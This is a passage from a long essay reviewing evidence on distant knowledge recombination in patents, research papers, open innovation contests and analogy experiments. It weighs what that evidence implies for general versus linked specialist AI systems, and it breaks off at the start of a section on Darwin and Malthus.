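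Kaplan and Vakili used citations to measure economic value and found that broader recombination had a weak advantage. Patents that drew on more distant or more diverse knowledge tended to receive more citations, but only the result for distance was statistically significant. Neither distance nor diversity had a statistically significant link with reaching the top 5% by citations. Patents that opened new topics were more valuable, with a 7.2% chance of reaching the top 5%, compared with 2.4% for otherwise similar patents. Distant recombination therefore had a direct link with higher value and an indirect link with lower value, because it made new topics less likely. The combined effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

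Their measure of distance could also miss some distant combinations. An inventor who put nanotubes into golf balls might cite only earlier golf ball patents, and the patent would look local. Patent examiners add some of the citations, so the list doesn't only show what the inventors used. A young field built around one kind of molecule may also not be typical of invention.

### What investors pay for

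Stock prices give a measure of a patent's value that doesn't rely on citations. *What Is the Price of Spanning Domain Boundaries?* (2026) compares the market valuations of more than 1.5 million patents owned by listed companies, estimated from how a company's share price moved around the time it received a patent. A patent counts as a distant recombination if it cites at least one patent outside its own class, and as a local recombination if it cites at least one within it. Many patents count as both.

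Local and distant recombination were both associated with higher valuations, but the increase was larger for local recombination. In one version of the analysis, in the appendices for *What Is the Price of Spanning Domain Boundaries?*, valuations were about 1.5% higher with local recombination and about 1.1% higher with distant recombination. The researchers think investors find distant combinations harder to evaluate, and companies find it harder to keep the profits from them. The second explanation is plausible because distant combinations drew more citations from outside their own class, where other companies may benefit instead.

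The result is different for the most successful patents. If a patent would otherwise have a 1% chance of being in the top 1% by citations, the estimates imply that distant recombination raises that chance to about 1.5% and local recombination to about 1.2%. For the top 1% by market value, distant recombination raises the chance from 1% to about 1.15%, while local recombination makes no clear difference.

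The contrast is sharper for distant classes that have few citation links with the patent's own class. Drawing on these classes raised the average valuation by 0.6%, compared with 1.05% for well-connected classes. But it raised the chance of being in the top 1% by citations to about 1.7%, compared with less than 1.1% for well-connected classes. This matches the pattern in the bell-curve example, where near search has the better average and far search produces more of the extreme successes, though the advantage of far search is much smaller here.

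These results also depend on how distance is measured. If a single outside citation is enough to count a patent as distant, patents with long reference lists are more likely to qualify. When the researchers instead used the proportion of outside citations, a higher proportion was associated with a slightly lower valuation.

The researchers also came closer than the studies of papers did to meeting the sceptics' fourth test, which requires something other than the inventors' own choices to change how distant a combination is. The American patent office put its records online in 1995 and made their full text searchable in 1998. As more patents from distant fields became searchable, inventors became slightly more likely to cite them. Correcting for this barely changed the estimated effects on market value. The correction is useful but doesn't amount to an experiment, because the records went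 online for everyone at once and other things changed in the same years.

### Outliers and the use of science

In *Exploring Uncharted Territory*, Kneeland, Schilling and Aharonson (2020) looked for patents unlike any earlier ones among 1.5 million filed between 1990 and 2000. They described each patent by which of 9,864 broad subclasses it belonged to, and called it an outlier if its list differed from that of every earlier patent by at least two subclasses. About 121,000 patents, or 7.9%, were outliers.

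Outliers received 20.8 citations on average, compared with 17.0 for other patents. This seems to contradict Fleming's finding that new combinations are less useful on average, but the comparison doesn't adjust for field or other differences between the patents. For instance, a patent that belongs to many subclasses is more likely to have a unique list of them, and may also receive citations from more fields.

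Kneeland and colleagues interviewed inventors of some of the most distant outliers and proposed three ways of reaching them: distant recombination, scientific reasoning and long search paths. An unusual invention is therefore not proof of a distant combination, because its inventor may have reasoned from a scientific theory or taken many small steps in one direction.

Science may also help inventors choose among combinations before they build anything. Ke and colleagues analysed nearly 3.7 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2009. Those that cited scientific papers had about twice the odds of being in the top 5% by citations for their field and year. The analysis adjusted for the number of inventors and the breadth of the patent, but companies with better laboratories may both read more science and produce better inventions.

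Ke and colleagues also describe a 2004 study in which Fleming and Olav Sorenson argued that science directs inventors towards more useful combinations. In 2018 Arts and Fleming found that exploring unfamiliar technology made breakthroughs less likely, but that relying on science could reduce this effect. If a theory can rule out bad combinations in advance, searching distant fields becomes less risky.

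### The cost of testing failures

Even when AI makes candidate ideas easy to generate, as in Branwen's loop, testing them may still be expensive. Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2015) note that creative industries such as film-making accept many expensive failures in the hope that one hit will pay for them. Whether this strategy is worthwhile for far search depends on what each test costs.

In the bell-curve example, an inventor who had to use every idea, good or bad, would do better with near search, because its average is 0 rather than −0.5. If a free test shows exactly how much each idea is worth, and the inventor drops any worth less than zero, the average gain per idea tested is about 0.40 from near search and 0.57 from far search. Far search does better here because its successes are larger and its failures are dropped.

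Any testing cost must be subtracted from these gains. Far search gains 0.17 more than near search before that cost, so near search is better if testing a distant idea costs over 0.17 more than testing a close one. This could easily happen, because a laboratory may need equipment and skills from both fields. If a test costs more than 0.57, neither search is worth doing.

The cost of each test also determines how many ideas a laboratory can afford to try. Suppose it has $100 million and wants at least one idea worth more than 3. At $1 million a test, it can test 100 ideas, which gives it a 98% chance of success with far search and a 13% chance with near search. At $10 million a test, it can test only ten, and the chances fall to 34% and about 1%. Far search still has the better odds, but about two in three laboratories using it would spend the full $100 million without finding such an idea.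 A large funder could spread that risk over many projects, but a small company might not survive the loss.

Searching for distant combinations should therefore be most useful where tests are quick and cheap. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program at little expense, so an AI system could try thousands of distant combinations and discard nearly all of them. A clinical trial is far more expensive and can harm patients, so a system that designs drugs could try only a few combinations.

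Patents, like published papers, leave out many failures. If inventors abandon distant combinations more often than close ones before applying for a patent, the true average for distant combinations is lower than these records suggest, and finding a successful one takes more testing.

Advocates of general AI and advocates of linked specialists both think distant knowledge is worth seeking for breakthroughs, and the evidence gives that view some support. It also helps the sceptics' case, because distant search is worthwhile in the example only if something selects the successes, and because new topics in the fullerene patents came mostly from nearby knowledge. The fullerene finding also suggests that a specialist system might open new lines of research without any link to other fields.

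Patents, like reference lists, don't show who must combine the distant knowledge, because they don't record how much the inventors understood or whether one person supplied all the knowledge. Cheap tests would make searching for distant combinations more attractive, whether the candidates came from one general model or from a program that paired specialist systems. A general model would have an advantage if it could reject more bad combinations before anyone paid to test them, but a linked system with good specialist critics might do this equally well.

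## Whether the joining is done by generalists, outsiders or teams

A breakthrough may combine distant knowledge because one person knew both fields well, because an outsider brought a familiar method into a field new to them, or because several specialists worked together. Studies of contests, careers and collaborations provide some evidence about which of these works best.

### A contest open to anyone

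Broadcast search means publishing a problem openly so that anyone from any field can send in a solution. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examined 166 problems that 26 companies posted on InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly. The companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of the problems, sometimes over several years. The data covered more than 12,000 scientists who had opened at least one problem.

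For each problem, company scientists and InnoCentive's staff wrote a statement of two or three pages and set a prize, which averaged about $30,000. InnoCentive then alerted its registered members, who eventually numbered about 80,000. On average, 241 people read the full statement and 10 sent in solutions, which the company judged without knowing who had written them.

The companies accepted solutions to 49 of the 166 problems, or 29.5%. That is impressive for problems that well-funded laboratories had failed to solve, though the companies may have posted only problems they thought outsiders could solve. Only 75 of roughly 1,640 submissions won a prize, or about one in 22.

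To measure distance, Jeppesen and Lakhani asked the people who had submitted solutions to rate the problem on a scale from 1 (inside their field of expertise) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). They received 320 complete answers, 39 of them from winners. The average rating was 2.9, so the typical solver was not working far from their own field.

Solvers who were further from the problem were more likely to win. After adjusting for differences such as the hours each person spent, Jeppesen and Lakhani report that each step up the distance scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. It is unclear whether they mean 3.3% of the existing chance or 3.3 percentage points, which would be a much larger effect when only 12% of respondents had won. The evidence is fairly weak, because the result was on the edge of statistical significance and weakened when they left out solutions from teams.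 Without adjustments, the correlation between distance and winning was only 0.09.

Women were also more likely to win, and this result was statistically stronger than the one for distance. Jeppesen and Lakhani treat women as social outsiders because they have often been kept out of central positions in science. But women were less likely than men to enter, so those who did may have been unusually confident in their solutions. We can learn little about distant knowledge from this finding.

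The contests have one clear advantage over papers and patents because they include failed attempts. They meet another of the sceptics' conditions less well, because entrants rated their distance from the problem after submitting, when many would have known the result. A physicist who won a chemistry contest may remember the problem as further from physics than it seemed at the time.

### Specialists with ready-made methods

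Solvers who listed fewer scientific interests were slightly more likely to win such contests, so generalists had no apparent advantage. Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007) had found a similar pattern when they compared problems in *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*. A problem was more likely to be solved when the people who submitted solutions had a wide range of interests between them but few interests each. An increase of one standard deviation in the range of interests raised the chance of success by 39%, while the number of submissions made no clear difference.

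The crowd was therefore broad even though its most successful members were fairly narrow. Advocates of linked specialists hope to achieve roughly the same thing with software. The measure of breadth is crude, because people chose their interests from a list when they registered. Two of the four authors worked for InnoCentive, though the other two, both academics, did the analysis.

Solvers mostly adapted existing solutions. Among the winners, 72.5% built partly or fully on earlier solutions, their own or other people's. Losing solvers reused earlier work to a similar degree, so reuse alone does not explain why the winners won.

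In one case, a company found a puzzling abnormality in a drug study and consulted leading toxicologists without success. A scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography, the study of proteins' structures from their crystals, solved the problem within weeks using methods common in her field. Another problem, to find a food-safe polymer that could deliver a substance, had four winners, who each used a different mechanism: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, an industrial scientist and a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin.

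About nine in ten respondents worked alone, and about eight in ten consulted nobody outside their team, if they had one. One person therefore usually made the connection. But that person needed deep knowledge of only one side of it, because the problem statement supplied much of the other side.

### Why the contests may flatter outsiders

The company's own specialists had usually tried each problem first. They would have solved many of the problems that needed only knowledge from their own field, so the ones the company posted were unusually likely to need something else. Insiders might do better on problems that no one has tried yet.

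The solvers also chose whether to enter. People who saw no use for their knowledge had no reason to, so we can't infer from the contests how a randomly chosen outsider would do. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that success rises with distance only up to a point and then falls, and that people beyond that point don't enter.

Distance can also put off people who might have useful ideas. Ihl, Kleer and Reerink, in *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing*, randomly assigned scientists nanotechnology research problems that were either close to or distant from their own work. The scientists paid less attention to the distant problems, and to take part in those they wanted more prize money and the right to license their inventions to others. Those who enter a distant contest anyway may have particularly good ideas. Such reluctance should matter less for software, since a developer can run a specialist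 system on every problem it accepts as input.

Company scientists had also done much of the work before the contest began, by isolating a problem, writing it up for people outside the field and deciding what would count as a solution. In ordinary research, an outsider may have to discover that the problem exists.

A 2014 experiment by Nikolaus Franke, Marion Poetz and Martin Schreier, published as *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, addresses some of these difficulties. They recruited carpenters, roofers and inline skaters. People in all three groups often don't wear their safety equipment (respirator masks for carpenters, safety belts for roofers and knee pads for skaters) because it is uncomfortable. The researchers asked for ideas to improve this equipment, and compared people working on their own group's problem with people working on another's.

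People from the other groups had more novel ideas, but their ideas had less potential for immediate use. The gain in novelty was larger when the two groups were further apart, and especially large among the most novel ideas. This resembles the trade-off in patents, where distant search does worse on average but can produce more of the extreme successes. Self-selection is a less likely explanation here, because the researchers decided which problem people worked on. But they measured the quality of ideas, not whether anyone built a successful product. They had also noticed beforehand that the three groups shared a problem, so the experiment shows what outsiders can contribute once somebody else has found the link.

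### Researchers who enter a distant field

Contests bring problems to outsiders, but scientists can also choose to publish in a field other than their own. Shi and Evans (2023) conclude in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* that surprising successes come mostly from people who do this. They analysed about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents.

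Uzzi and colleagues split each paper's references into pairs of journals. Shi and Evans use a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of points. A paper that cites five journals becomes one link between five points rather than ten pairs. Shi and Evans build one hypergraph from the journals each paper cites, which they call its context, and another from the keywords that describe its subject, which they call its content.

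Their model assumes that every journal or keyword belongs partly to several hidden groups, which turn out to resemble scientific fields. For each item i, the model estimates the probability θ(i, d) that it belongs to group d, and these probabilities add up to 1. The closeness of a combination is the probability that all its members belong to the same group:

closeness = Σ over groups d of [θ(1, d) × θ(2, d) × … × θ(n, d)]

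surprise = −log(closeness)

The model also scores each item's prominence, because scientists use some journals and keywords far more than others. It multiplies closeness by these scores to predict how often a combination will appear in the next year's papers. Shi and Evans tested the model by giving it one real combination from the following year and one random combination of the same size. With keywords, it picked the real one at least 95% of the time in all three collections. With journals, it did so 99% of the time in biomedicine, 88% in physics and 83% for patents, where technology classes take the place of journals.

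Suppose there are two groups, one for light and one for radio. Let the journal Lasers have probabilities (0.9, 0.1), Optics (0.8, 0.2) and Radar (0.1, 0.9).

| Journals cited | Closeness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers, Optics | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Lasers, Radar | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Lasers, Optics, Radar | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 2.41 |

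A single distant journal is enough to make an otherwise conventional list surprising, so a high score is consistent with the earlier finding that successful papers are mostly conventional but have an unusual part.

A drawback of the formula is that adding a journal can never lower the surprise. If a paper that cites the journals Lasers and Optics adds a second optics journal with the same probabilities as Optics, its surprise rises from 0.30 to 0.54, even though it draws on no new field. Papers with more references also tend to receive more citations, so the length of reference lists may explain part of the link between surprise and impact.

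Surprising papers are much more likely to be hits, which Shi and Evans define as papers in the top 10% by citations for their year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising journals were four times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were highly surprising in both ways were hits. The most surprising patents were twice as likely as random ones to be hits.

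Papers that won Nobel prizes had surprising combinations of keywords, but the combinations of journals they cited were less surprising than average. Shi and Evans attribute this to the conservatism of the communities that award prizes. The pattern could also mean that many of the greatest discoveries join unfamiliar things within one field, as most of the fullerene patents that opened new topics did.

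To find out who produces surprising work, they compared three measures:

- Career novelty is the surprise of the list of journals in which a scientist has published, averaged over a paper's authors.
- Team novelty is the surprise of the combined list for all the authors.
- Expedition novelty is the average distance between the journals on that combined list and the journal that published the new paper.

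In the example above, an author who had published only in Lasers would travel a distance of 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 to publish in Optics, and 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 to publish in Radar.

Biomedical papers from the most distant expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits. The chance of a hit rose more slowly with career and team novelty than with the distance of the expedition, and expeditions did well even when the authors had ordinary careers and the team was not diverse. The pattern was stronger in physics. Among patents, expeditions had no significant link with hits, which Shi and Evans think is because inventors cross fields so often that doing so no longer stands out.

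On this evidence, outsiders do better than both diverse teams and people with varied careers, even though Uzzi and colleagues found that teams were 37.7% more likely than lone authors to add unusual combinations to conventional work. But the three measures are not quite comparable, because career and team novelty rise with the number of journals in which people have published, whether or not those journals are diverse, while expedition novelty is an average. The slower rise for careers and teams may be partly due to this poorer measure.

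The journal's referees raised other reservations in the published *Peer Review File*. One pointed out that many surprising combinations are "crackpot ideas" that never reach print, so the few that survive review are bound to look successful. Shi and Evans agreed that their measure applies only to work that has passed peer review, and added this as a limitation. The referee recommended no further changes but remained concerned about the strength of the claims. Another referee asked how expeditions differed from the interdisciplinary research that others had already studied, and was satisfied after Shi and Evans explained their measures and discussed the earlier work.

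The objection about unpublished work may be most serious for expeditions, because a physicist who sends a paper to a biology journal has to convince reviewers who don't know her and may distrust her methods. The measure also records where people published before, not what they knew. The physicist might have spent two years learning biology before she wrote the paper, in which case one person did combine both fields.

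### Wider individuals or teams of specialists

In *Grand challenges and emergent modes of convergence science* (2021), Alexander Petersen, Mohammed Ahmed and Ioannis Pavlidis compared two ways of crossing fields in brain science. Researchers can cover a wider range of topics, or they can work with people from other kinds of university department. Papers that did both received 16% more citations than papers that did neither. Collaboration across disciplines was especially important for joining distant topics, but papers that covered distant topics without collaborators from other disciplines were becoming more common. Petersen and colleagues call this a shortcut and worry that large funding programmes encourage it.

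These are correlations, and well-funded groups may more easily recruit from other departments and attract citations. But the result suggests that people who widen their own range don't fully replace specialists from the other field.

In *Superman or the Fantastic Four?* (2006), Alva Taylor and Henrich Greve found a different pattern in comic books. Individual creators with experience of many genres were more innovative than teams whose members had the same range of experience between them. One person may combine ideas more easily because they don't have to explain them to anyone else. But comics require much less technical training than brain science, so one person can master several genres more easily than several sciences.

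Eduardo Melero and Neus Palomeras, in *The Renaissance Man is not dead!* (2015), argue that generalist inventors help a team combine what its specialists know, particularly where the technology is uncertain. A broad but shallow AI system that links specialist systems would have the same role.

Whether breadth or depth is better may also depend on how fast a field moves. Florenta Teodoridis, Michaël Bikard and Keyvan Vakili studied mathematicians before and after the Soviet collapse, which suddenly exposed Western researchers to a large body of Soviet work. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (2019), they report that generalists did better in areas that changed slowly, while specialists did better in areas that sped up, because they could understand and use the new results. An outside event caused the change, so this is better evidence than a simple comparison of careers.

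### Why human specialists are not like narrow AI

The specialists who won many of the contests could also reason about things outside their specialty, as people generally can. The crystallographer relied mostly on abilities other than crystallography to read a toxicology problem, understand what the company wanted, recognise that a method from her own field applied, and explain her solution to people who had not expected it. So although specialists won many of the contests and outsiders wrote many of the hits, this doesn't show that AI can succeed without being general.

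A narrow AI system may have none of these abilities. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins takes in a sequence of amino acids and returns a structure. It could not interpret a written statement of the toxicology problem or identify protein structure as relevant to it, so sending the problem to a thousand such programs would produce no useful answers.

In the contests, solvers could succeed without being experts in the problem's field. But every solver had general understanding, so the contests can't show whether someone could succeed without it. About 65% of the respondents had doctorates, and all could read a scientific problem and judge whether they had something to offer.

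Developers might supply this understanding separately, with a language model that translates each problem into a form the specialist systems can use. That model would still be general, but the contests give some reason to think its knowledge could be shallow, since a problem statement of two or three pages was often enough for a human outsider.

The closest AI equivalent of InnoCentive's crowd would be many copies of one general model, each with extra training in a different field. Every copy could read any problem and would bring its own field's methods. We can't tell from the human evidence whether such a group would do better than a single model with all the same knowledge. A person who studies ten fields has less time to master each, which may be why solvers with fewer interests did slightly better. An AI model with enough training might be able to learn many fields without knowing each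 one less well.

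## How people notice and use analogies from distant fields

A person or an AI model can know two fields and still not notice that knowledge from one would solve a problem in the other. Psychologists who study analogy therefore split the linking step into three. Retrieval is recalling a case from another field, as Mourou did when he thought of radar while working on lasers. Mapping is matching the parts of that case to the parts of the problem, as he did by treating a light pulse like a microwave pulse. Evaluation is checking whether the solution still works after the transfer, which for Mourou meant finding out whether he could compress a light pulse after stretching it.

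Which of these usually fails matters for AI design, because a program may be able to suggest cases but not judge them.

### The fortress and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak gave students a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. How can a doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour without destroying the healthy tissue? One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

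Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, so a large force would set off the mines, but small groups can pass safely. The general divides his army and sends a group down each road, and they all reach the fortress together. When Gick and Holyoak told these students that the story might help, 76% found at least part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of students who had read no story.

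Another experiment tested whether students would notice the analogy themselves. They memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall, and then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, only 3 did, and 2 of those gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. So the students without a hint had the knowledge they needed, much like the language models in Patel's question.

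These groups were small, but the pattern recurred across several experiments. According to Pedone (2001), about 10% of people find the converging solution without a story, about 30% find it with one, and roughly another 50% find it after a hint. About half of the participants could therefore use the analogy but did not notice it without the hint.

Working on the problem before reading the story didn't help either. Scientists sometimes describe coming across the answer to a problem while stuck on it, so Gick and Holyoak had some students try the tumour problem for ten minutes before they read the story. Without a hint, 35% of them then solved it, compared with 41% of those who read the story first.

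### Comparing two examples

People notice an analogy more often if they have already compared two examples of the same idea. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, gave students the fortress story and another about a fire chief, whose crew surrounds a blaze and throws many buckets of water at once. They also asked some students to describe how the two stories were alike. Among the students who made this comparison, 47% solved the tumour problem before any hint, versus 16% of those who only read the stories.

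After a hint, the two groups did about equally well (68% and 74%), so comparing the stories helped students notice the analogy but didn't make them better at using it. This is probably because comparison leaves people with a more abstract idea, such as "many weak forces can converge on a target", which they can recall without thinking of armies or fires. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, found a similar benefit among novices learning to negotiate, who did much better after comparing two cases than after studying them separately.

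The effect was fragile, however. When students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before the tumour problem, only 11% of those who had compared the stories solved it unaided, about the same share as among people who had read no story. In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak made the benefit last a week, but this took three stories, detailed questions about them and a reworded problem that emphasised what it shared with the stories.

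### Surface and structure

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory explains what makes an analogy work. It separates the attributes of objects, such as being made of stone, from the relations between them, such as one thing surrounding another. An analogy matches each object in a familiar case with one in the new problem so that the same relations hold, whether or not the objects look alike. People prefer to match relations that belong to a connected system, such as a chain of causes, rather than isolated ones.

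The fortress story maps onto the tumour problem like this:

| Part of the structure | Fortress story | Tumour problem |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Fortress | Tumour |
| Means | Army | Rays |
| Requirement | Capturing the fortress takes the whole army | Destroying the tumour takes high intensity |
| Obstacle | A large force on one road sets off the mines | A strong ray along one path destroys healthy tissue |
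| Solution | Small groups converge from different roads | Weak rays converge from different directions |

A person solving the problem starts with every cell except the bottom right one, and fills it in by applying the army solution to the tumour. The match is imperfect because the mines would destroy the army itself, whereas the rays would destroy the tissue around the tumour. This difference doesn't affect the solution, but the person has to work that out.

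A fortress and a tumour have almost no attributes in common, which makes the analogy between them hard to recall. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) asked people to read a large set of stories, and later showed them new stories that resembled the old ones in different ways. When asked to write down any old story that came to mind, people mostly recalled stories with similar characters and objects. But when they rated how well conclusions from one story would apply to the other, they gave higher ratings to pairs with the same causal structure.

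Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, varied the two kinds of similarity separately. Students read about a physics laboratory that repairs a sealed lightbulb by aiming several weak beams at its filament. The beams were either lasers, which resemble the rays in the tumour problem, or ultrasound. The laboratory used weak beams either because a strong one would break the glass, a constraint like the one in the tumour problem, or because it had no strong machine.

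| Beam | Reason for weak beams | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | Fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound | Fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser | No strong machine | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound | No strong machine | 13% | 47% |

Changing lasers to ultrasound made students much less likely to solve the problem unaided, but made no significant difference once they had a hint. Changing the reason for using weak beams made them less likely to solve it both before and after the hint. The percentages are rough, with only about 15 students in each row, but the pattern agrees with Gentner's. Surface similarity affects whether people think of a case, while structural similarity affects both whether they think of it and whether they can use it.

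Gentner and colleagues modelled this with a program called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". It first makes a quick, crude comparison with everything in memory, then carefully compares the structure of the few best matches. If the crude stage discards a far analogy, the careful stage cannot recover it. A shallow linker of specialist systems has the same limitation.

Expertise may help people evaluate analogies more than it helps them recall useful ones. Gentner and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Laura Novick in which expert mathematicians, like novices, often began by recalling problems that were only superficially similar, but the experts rejected them more quickly.

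### What scientists and designers do

If far analogies are so hard to notice, scientists may rarely use them. In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar tested this by spending a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories and recording their weekly meetings. He counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, of which 40 compared things within the same organism, 57 compared different organisms, and only two came from outside biology. In one of those two, a scientist explained that a laboratory method for copying DNA could produce a result by chance, just as a monkey at a typewriter might produce Shakespeare.

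The scientists used both of these distant analogies to explain something to colleagues. They used 23 analogies to form hypotheses, all from within biology. Dunbar also found that the scientists seldom remembered their analogies afterwards, which is a reason to distrust stories about famous discoveries. He suggests that many distant analogies in such stories may have helped scientists explain an idea they already had.

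The better defence of far analogy is that Dunbar's categories understate the distance between some fields. He would count a comparison between a malaria gene and a clam gene as biological, though researchers on malaria and clams may hardly ever read each other's work. Distant analogies may also be important even if they are rare. Two in 16 weekly meetings is about six a year for each laboratory, and one good one might matter more than dozens of minor comparisons. But both of those, and the only two others Dunbar found elsewhere in his recordings, were explanations.

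Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014), in *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources*, studied a larger number of ideas and used a continuous measure of distance. The ideas came from OpenIDEO, a website where people propose solutions to social problems such as electronic waste and cite the examples that inspired them. For electronic waste, a nearby source might be a small recycling scheme, and a distant one might be edible food packaging. The researchers used topic modelling to measure how far each source was from the problem. Expert panels had shortlisted 110 of the 707 proposals that cited such examples, judging them on novelty and likely usefulness.

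Proposals with more distant sources were less likely to reach the shortlist. Each one-unit increase in average distance, slightly more than one standard deviation, lowered the odds by about a third, with a plausible range of 9% to about 50%. The pattern was much the same in all 12 design challenges. Proposals that relied on the most distant sources did about as well as those that cited none.

This is a correlation, and it covers only the sources that people cited. It also concerns the typical proposal, so the most distant sources could still have inspired a few outstanding ones, as with patents. Other experiments have had conflicting results. Chan and Schunn (2015) suggest this may be because combining distant concepts makes ideas more novel without making them more creative overall. That would fit the experiment with carpenters, roofers and skaters, where people from other groups had more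 novel but less immediately useful ideas.

Chan and colleagues think distant sources do badly because they take a lot of work to use. A designer has to ignore irrelevant details, find the useful principle and adapt it to the new problem. They suggest that outsiders may do well in contests because they are already experts in the distant field and can skip much of this work. This is plausible, but they note that hardly anyone has tested it directly, and outsiders might instead succeed because they see the problem differently.

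### Searching by purpose

Molecular biologists could search databases for analogies instead of relying on memory. They did so for 31 of the 57 analogies between organisms that Dunbar recorded, looking for genes whose sequences resembled that of the gene they were studying. If they knew what the matching gene did, they could guess that theirs did the same. This works because genes with similar sequences often have a common ancestor and a similar function, whereas surface similarity is a less reliable guide in most fields.

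In *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining* (2017), Tom Hope, Joel Chan, Aniket Kittur and Dafna Shahaf tried to build a more general search. They collected descriptions of product ideas and paid people to mark which words described each product's purpose and which described its mechanism, or how it works. A neural network then learned separate embeddings for purpose and mechanism, which let a program look for products with a similar purpose but a different mechanism. For Mourou's problem, such a search would look for other ways to amplify a strong pulse without damaging the amplifier, and would give less weight to whether the pulse was light. In an experiment, people who saw products found this way were more likely to have creative ideas than those who saw the results of an ordinary text search.

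In *Augmenting Scientific Creativity with an Analogical Search Engine* (2022), Hyeonsu Kang, Hope, Kittur and others later built a version for scientific papers and tested it on scientists' own research problems. The most useful papers partially matched the scientist's problem, since a paper on the same problem offers little that is new and one on a very different problem is hard to apply. In both studies the program retrieved possible analogies, while people mapped them to the problem and judged which ideas were good.

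Swanson's method searched for shared intermediate terms, so it would miss two fields that solve the same problem but use different vocabulary. Searching by purpose could find such pairs if the network recognises the purpose in both fields, but like Drexler's matching program, it would need broad training to do so.

### Tests of language models

In 1987 Holyoak and Koh remarked that a program with the expertise of both a physicist and a physician still could not apply its knowledge of lasers and filaments to a tumour. Language models have since weakened that claim. Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023) that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of the text-based analogy problems they tested.

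A model might do well on familiar puzzles because it has seen similar ones in training. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) by altering the test materials. In one puzzle, "abcd" becomes "abce", and the solver must change "ijkl" in the same way. When solvers had to use a rearranged alphabet, people still did well, but the GPT models did much worse. On analogies between stories, the order of the answer options also affected the models' answers but not people's.

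Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2025 that GPT-4 could solve the altered alphabet puzzles if it was allowed to write and run code. They argued that the models had trouble counting positions in a list, and that this was little evidence of how well they grasped analogies. The reply is reasonable for the letter puzzles, but it doesn't explain why the order of the options mattered for the stories.

These tests measure mapping much more than retrieval, because the model receives both halves of the analogy. *AnaloBench* (2024), by Xiao Ye and colleagues, came closer to testing retrieval by asking models to find an analogous story in a large collection. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones at this task or when the stories were long. All these results come from models much weaker than those of 2026, so they are a poor guide to current systems.

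Researchers could test a language model with an unpublished problem whose solution has the same structure as a known result in a distant field. The tumour problem would be a poor choice, since many psychology textbooks print the solution. They could give the model only the problem, then repeat the test with a hint naming the other field. If the model did much better with the hint, it would have the same weakness as Gick and Holyoak's students.

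### Retrieval or evaluation

The experiments with students suggest that people have more trouble recalling a relevant analogy than applying it, since a vague hint raised the success rate from 3 in 15 to 11 in 12. This favours linking specialists, because if a search tool could provide such hints, specialists might make connections they would otherwise miss, without any one person or model having to know both fields in advance.

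But the students' hint was better than anything a search tool could offer, because it referred to only three stories, one of which was certain to help. A tool that searched all of science would return mostly useless candidates, as searches based on Swanson's method do, so most of the effort would move from finding candidates to evaluating them.

The fortress story was also easy to understand and apply, but real cases can require much more knowledge, as another result from Gick and Holyoak illustrates. They asked some students to solve the general's problem themselves, and many suggested sending small groups of soldiers down one road, one after another. Of those who did, 42% later suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the others. Gick and Holyoak classed this as a false analogy, because every dose would affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. That is right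 for the puzzle, but doctors often do spread real radiotherapy over several weeks, partly because healthy tissue tends to recover between doses better than tumours do.

Judging the idea requires knowing how tissue responds to radiation, which nobody could learn from the general's story or from a program that matches purposes. A specialist in that one field could supply this knowledge once someone had asked the question clearly. Understanding both fields matters more when it is unclear which differences between them are important. The person or system judging the analogy then has to know why the solution worked in its original field and what might stop it from working in the new one.

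## What crossed between fields in historical breakthroughs

Unlike reference lists and patent files, historians' accounts and discoverers' recollections sometimes show how well a person understood each of the fields they joined. Four questions help compare these cases: what crossed from one field to another, who understood both fields, how they came to understand them, and whether a message from a specialist would have been enough. The last question matters most for AI, because separate specialist systems can combine their knowledge only by exchanging messages.

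### Malthus's argument in Darwin's theory

By 1838 Charles Darwin knew that breeders improve animals and plants by choosing which ones reproduce. He had questioned breeders and gardeners for more than a year, but how selection could work in nature "remained for some time a mystery to me", he wrote in a passage quoted by PBS. He then read Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*, a work of political economy.

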